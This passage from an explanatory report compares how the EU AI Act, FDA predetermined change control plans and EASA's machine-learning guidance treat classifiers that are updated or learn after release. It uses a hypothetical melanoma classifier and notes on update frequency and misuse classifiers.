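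The article sets no minimum accuracy, recovery time or test. It leaves measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage, and the difficulties with the resilience index suggest that these benchmarks will be hard to agree on. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. This is simple for a fixed classifier, but the provider of one that keeps changing would need to declare a minimum accuracy and show that the classifier stays above it.

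### Approving a plan for changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their application to sell a device. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application each time. The FDA first finalised its guidance for AI devices on 4 December 2024. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) suggests that the plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

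The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. For the skin clinic's classifier, the manufacturer might write:

1. **Change.** Once a quarter, the manufacturer may recalibrate the melanoma score by adjusting $a$ and $b$. The network's weights stay the same.
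2. **Method.** It fits the two numbers on recent photographs with confirmed diagnoses, then compares the old and new scores on other confirmed cases. It releases the new version only if that version misses no more melanomas and sends at most 5% more patients for review.
3. **Impact.** Recent diagnoses may leave out patients who never had a biopsy, so the manufacturer adds a random sample of supposed moles. It can return to the old version within an hour.

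The FDA thus decides which kinds of change are acceptable, and the manufacturer decides whether each new version meets the conditions. This fits the evidence from the transplant study, where adjusting one or two numbers was safe but refitting 15 on little data was not. The plan also depends on an adequate test, which would need about 200 melanomas to distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 20%. If the manufacturer collects 700 confirmed cases with the usual share of melanomas, only about 14 will be melanomas. It would have to pool several quarters or add older cases, and the older cases might not represent the new conditions.

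Test-time adaptation would be hard to fit into such a plan. The manufacturer could describe the update rule in advance, but it couldn't test each resulting classifier on labelled cases before the next patient arrived. Instead, it would have to validate the rule on many streams of photographs and limit how much the weights can change. An unforeseen repair, such as one proposed by a language model after an unfamiliar failure, would probably need a new application.

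### Why aviation freezes the model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the strictest of the three. Its second guidance document on machine learning, a concept paper from March 2024, covers only models that are "frozen" when approved and excludes those that keep learning in operation. The guidance is provisional, but for now it offers such classifiers no route to approval.

The AI Act allows a system to learn after release if its developers control the feedback loops. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed rules for aviation in response to the Act's high-risk requirements, which include Article 15.

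The concept paper also limits where applicants can use machine learning. Aviation engineers grade components from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. For aircraft systems, EASA will initially reject machine learning at levels A and B, and will accept models that learn without labels only at level D. Applicants must describe how the system operates in degraded modes, and they may need extra safeguards against risks that remain because nobody can fully explain the model. EASA's approach therefore combines a fixed classifier with fallbacks.

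A frozen model can still become outdated. In a paper for an aviation conference, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage data drift and declining performance after deployment. A monitor can raise an alarm, but people have to prepare and approve the correction.

EASA's next concept paper may make this position harder to maintain. According to the June 2026 announcement, the draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. Without a pilot to take over, an aircraft needs another fallback when its classifier rejects an input. Keeping the model frozen allows for a backup controller with a verified safe action but rules out a classifier that retrains itself in flight.

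### The three regimes compared

The table sets the rules beside the four goals.

| Goal | AI Act, Article 15 | FDA change plans | EASA's 2024 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Required, with no numerical minimum | Each change must keep the device safe and effective | Required in all foreseeable conditions |
| Graceful degradation | Backup and fail-safe plans are an option | Not the purpose of a plan | Applicants must describe degraded modes |
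| Recovery | Response to attacks required where appropriate, with no time limit | Allowed without a new application if the plan describes it | Outside the guidance if the model learns in operation |
| Improvement | Allowed if developers control feedback loops | Allowed without a new application if the plan describes it | Outside the guidance if the model learns in operation |

None of the three requires a classifier to repair itself or to improve after each disturbance, so supporters of training for all four goals together would have to justify the last two by their results.

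How quickly a regulator should allow updates depends on how fast conditions change and how much harm a bad update can do. In Perth, the average error was 2.73 beds with monthly retraining and 4.08 with yearly retraining. If every version needed an approval that took a year, the hospital would lose much of the benefit, so it makes sense to authorise a plan for updates in advance there. The runway markings a landing system must recognise change slowly, and one bad update could affect a whole fleet in the same week. Freezing that model between approvals loses less accuracy than it would at the hospital and prevents a much worse failure.

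Misuse classifiers face the fastest-changing opponents, but none of these three approval routes applies to them unless the surrounding system counts as high-risk under the law. Otherwise, the developer decides when to update and which results to publish. A change plan would suit these classifiers too. The developer could state in advance how many wrong refusals and missed cases it will accept, and test every new version on the same labelled sample of queries. An outside evaluator could check the results after release, so that urgent updates would not have to wait.
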